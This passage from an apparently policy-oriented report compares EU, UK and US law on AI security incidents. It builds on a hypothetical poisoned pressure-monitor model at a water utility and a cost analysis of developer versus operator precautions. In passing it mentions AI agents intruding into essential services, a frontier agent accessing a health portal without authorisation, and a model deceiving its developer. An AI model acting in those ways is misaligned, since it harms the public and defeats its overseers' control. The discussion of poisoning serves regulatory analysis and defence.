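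It is also unclear whether a poisoned model counts as a "vulnerability" under the Cyber Resilience Act, since the term fits a coding error better than false training data. In this case the supplier would probably have to report anyway, because an intruder tampered with its product. If the false records had come from a public dataset, there would have been no break-in to report. And if the supplier provided the monitor only as an online service, the Act might not apply.

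People who fell ill could claim compensation from the supplier under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The supplier couldn't reduce what it owes them by blaming the intruder. The directive doesn't compensate the utility for its own losses, so how much it can recover depends on the contract. If the burst costs the utility €3 million and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of €80,000, the utility bears the remaining €2.92 million. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have eased the burden of proof in some claims.

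If the same thing had happened in December 2026, NIS2 and the supplier's duty to report would already have applied, but no EU law would have specifically required the supplier to protect the monitor against poisoning.

### The UK's unfinished bill

The UK's NIS Regulations 2018 cover water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people, so they would cover this utility. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and larger firms that run other organisations' IT, as a minister told the Lords in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief. The Bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, which might include the maker of the pressure monitor.

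Organisations under the bill would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, even if no service had yet failed. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that digital and IT service providers and data centres would also have to identify the customers an incident was likely to have harmed and keep them informed. The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. According to compliancehub.wiki (2026), most practical effects are likely to come only around 2028, after ministers have written detailed regulations.

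The government has changed its mind about how far the bill should deal with AI. When a Commons committee debated amendments on AI failures in February 2026, the minister opposed them, saying that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). After the summer's intrusions by AI agents, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to consider how the bill could protect essential services from such threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. It says detailed rules will follow after consultation.

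Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the minister's plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro that reporting duties might apply only to the operators of essential services, which are the victims (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and large language models (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Another group of peers found the bill too weak on security standards generally (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

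The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, gives developers duties of the kind Polo wanted. The code is voluntary, so a utility can rely on it only by writing it into a contract. It assigns 13 principles to developers, operators and the people who control data, and it covers poisoning directly. Under the code, organisations that use poorly documented models should justify the choice. A European standards body has since based a technical standard on it.

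In December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced plans, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, to ban ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure operators through a separate National Security Bill. The ban may affect extortion groups more directly, because it would lower B, the attacker's benefit in the earlier inequality, without operators having to change their software. It would do little against states, which don't want the money, and a hospital that couldn't restore its records could no longer try to recover them by paying.

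### Reporting and state laws in the US

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. Sector rules cover electricity, water and medical devices. In 2022 Congress also passed CIRCIA, a reporting law for all critical infrastructure. It gives operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

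Companies complained about the proposed rule's cost, wide scope and overlap with other federal rules. CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. There was no sign of a published rule at the start of December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected time for it to take effect. If the pressure monitor had failed in an American city in December 2026, the utility would have had no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA. Once the rule applies, an incident that came through a supplier could be reportable, but the utility would still have the main duty to report it.

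US states have regulated the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

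These laws would not cover the poisoned pressure monitor because its model is far too small. They could also fail to cover an intrusion by a frontier agent. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so unauthorised access to a health statistics portal wouldn't qualify on that ground. The access might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

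### Should the developer or the operator be responsible?

The argument for putting duties on developers is that only they can change the model. They hold the training data, can see whether the same failure affects many customers, and can fix it for all of them with one repair. But a developer doesn't know which valve matters most in a given town, or whether the control room ignores alarms. Developers of general-purpose models know even less about where customers will use them.

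Operators know the plant, and they decide whether to use a model, what it can control and what happens when it fails. Many of the recorded attacks on utilities used weak passwords or exposed equipment that no model developer could have fixed. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the UK's NCSC looked at attacks in general in its 2026 review and found that most successful ones still exploited known flaws, weak credentials or tricks on people. These are reasons to place duties on operators, but even a well-run utility can install a poisoned model without knowing it.

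Letting the developer and the utility share the damages and choose their own precautions can go wrong, though it may seem fairest. Suppose a poisoned monitor would cause €5 million in damage and has a 2 percent chance of doing so each year. The developer can cut that chance to 0.5 percent by spending €10,000 per customer to check its training data. The utility can prevent 80 percent of the remaining damage by spending €8,000 a year on a separate gauge and alarm.

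| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected damage | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Developer's checks only | €10,000 | €25,000 | €35,000 |
| Utility's gauge only | €8,000 | €20,000 | €28,000 |
| Both | €18,000 | €5,000 | €23,000 |

Taking both precautions costs society the least. But if the developer pays for all the damage, the utility has no financial reason to buy the gauge. If the utility pays for all of it, the developer has no reason to make the checks unless customers demand them. An equal split also fails, because once the utility has a gauge, the developer's checks prevent €15,000 of expected damage but save the developer only €7,500, which is less than the checks cost.

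An equal split could work with other numbers, but a legislature rarely knows the numbers. This is a reason to require certain precautions from each side directly, as the EU does with Article 15 for developers and NIS2 for operators, and to use liability for what those rules miss. Direct requirements cost more to supervise, and small developers and small utilities will find the paperwork hardest to afford. The UK and US approach of starting with operators' reports is cheaper and may reveal which precautions are worth requiring, but regulators learn about a poisoned model only after an operator has noticed something wrong.
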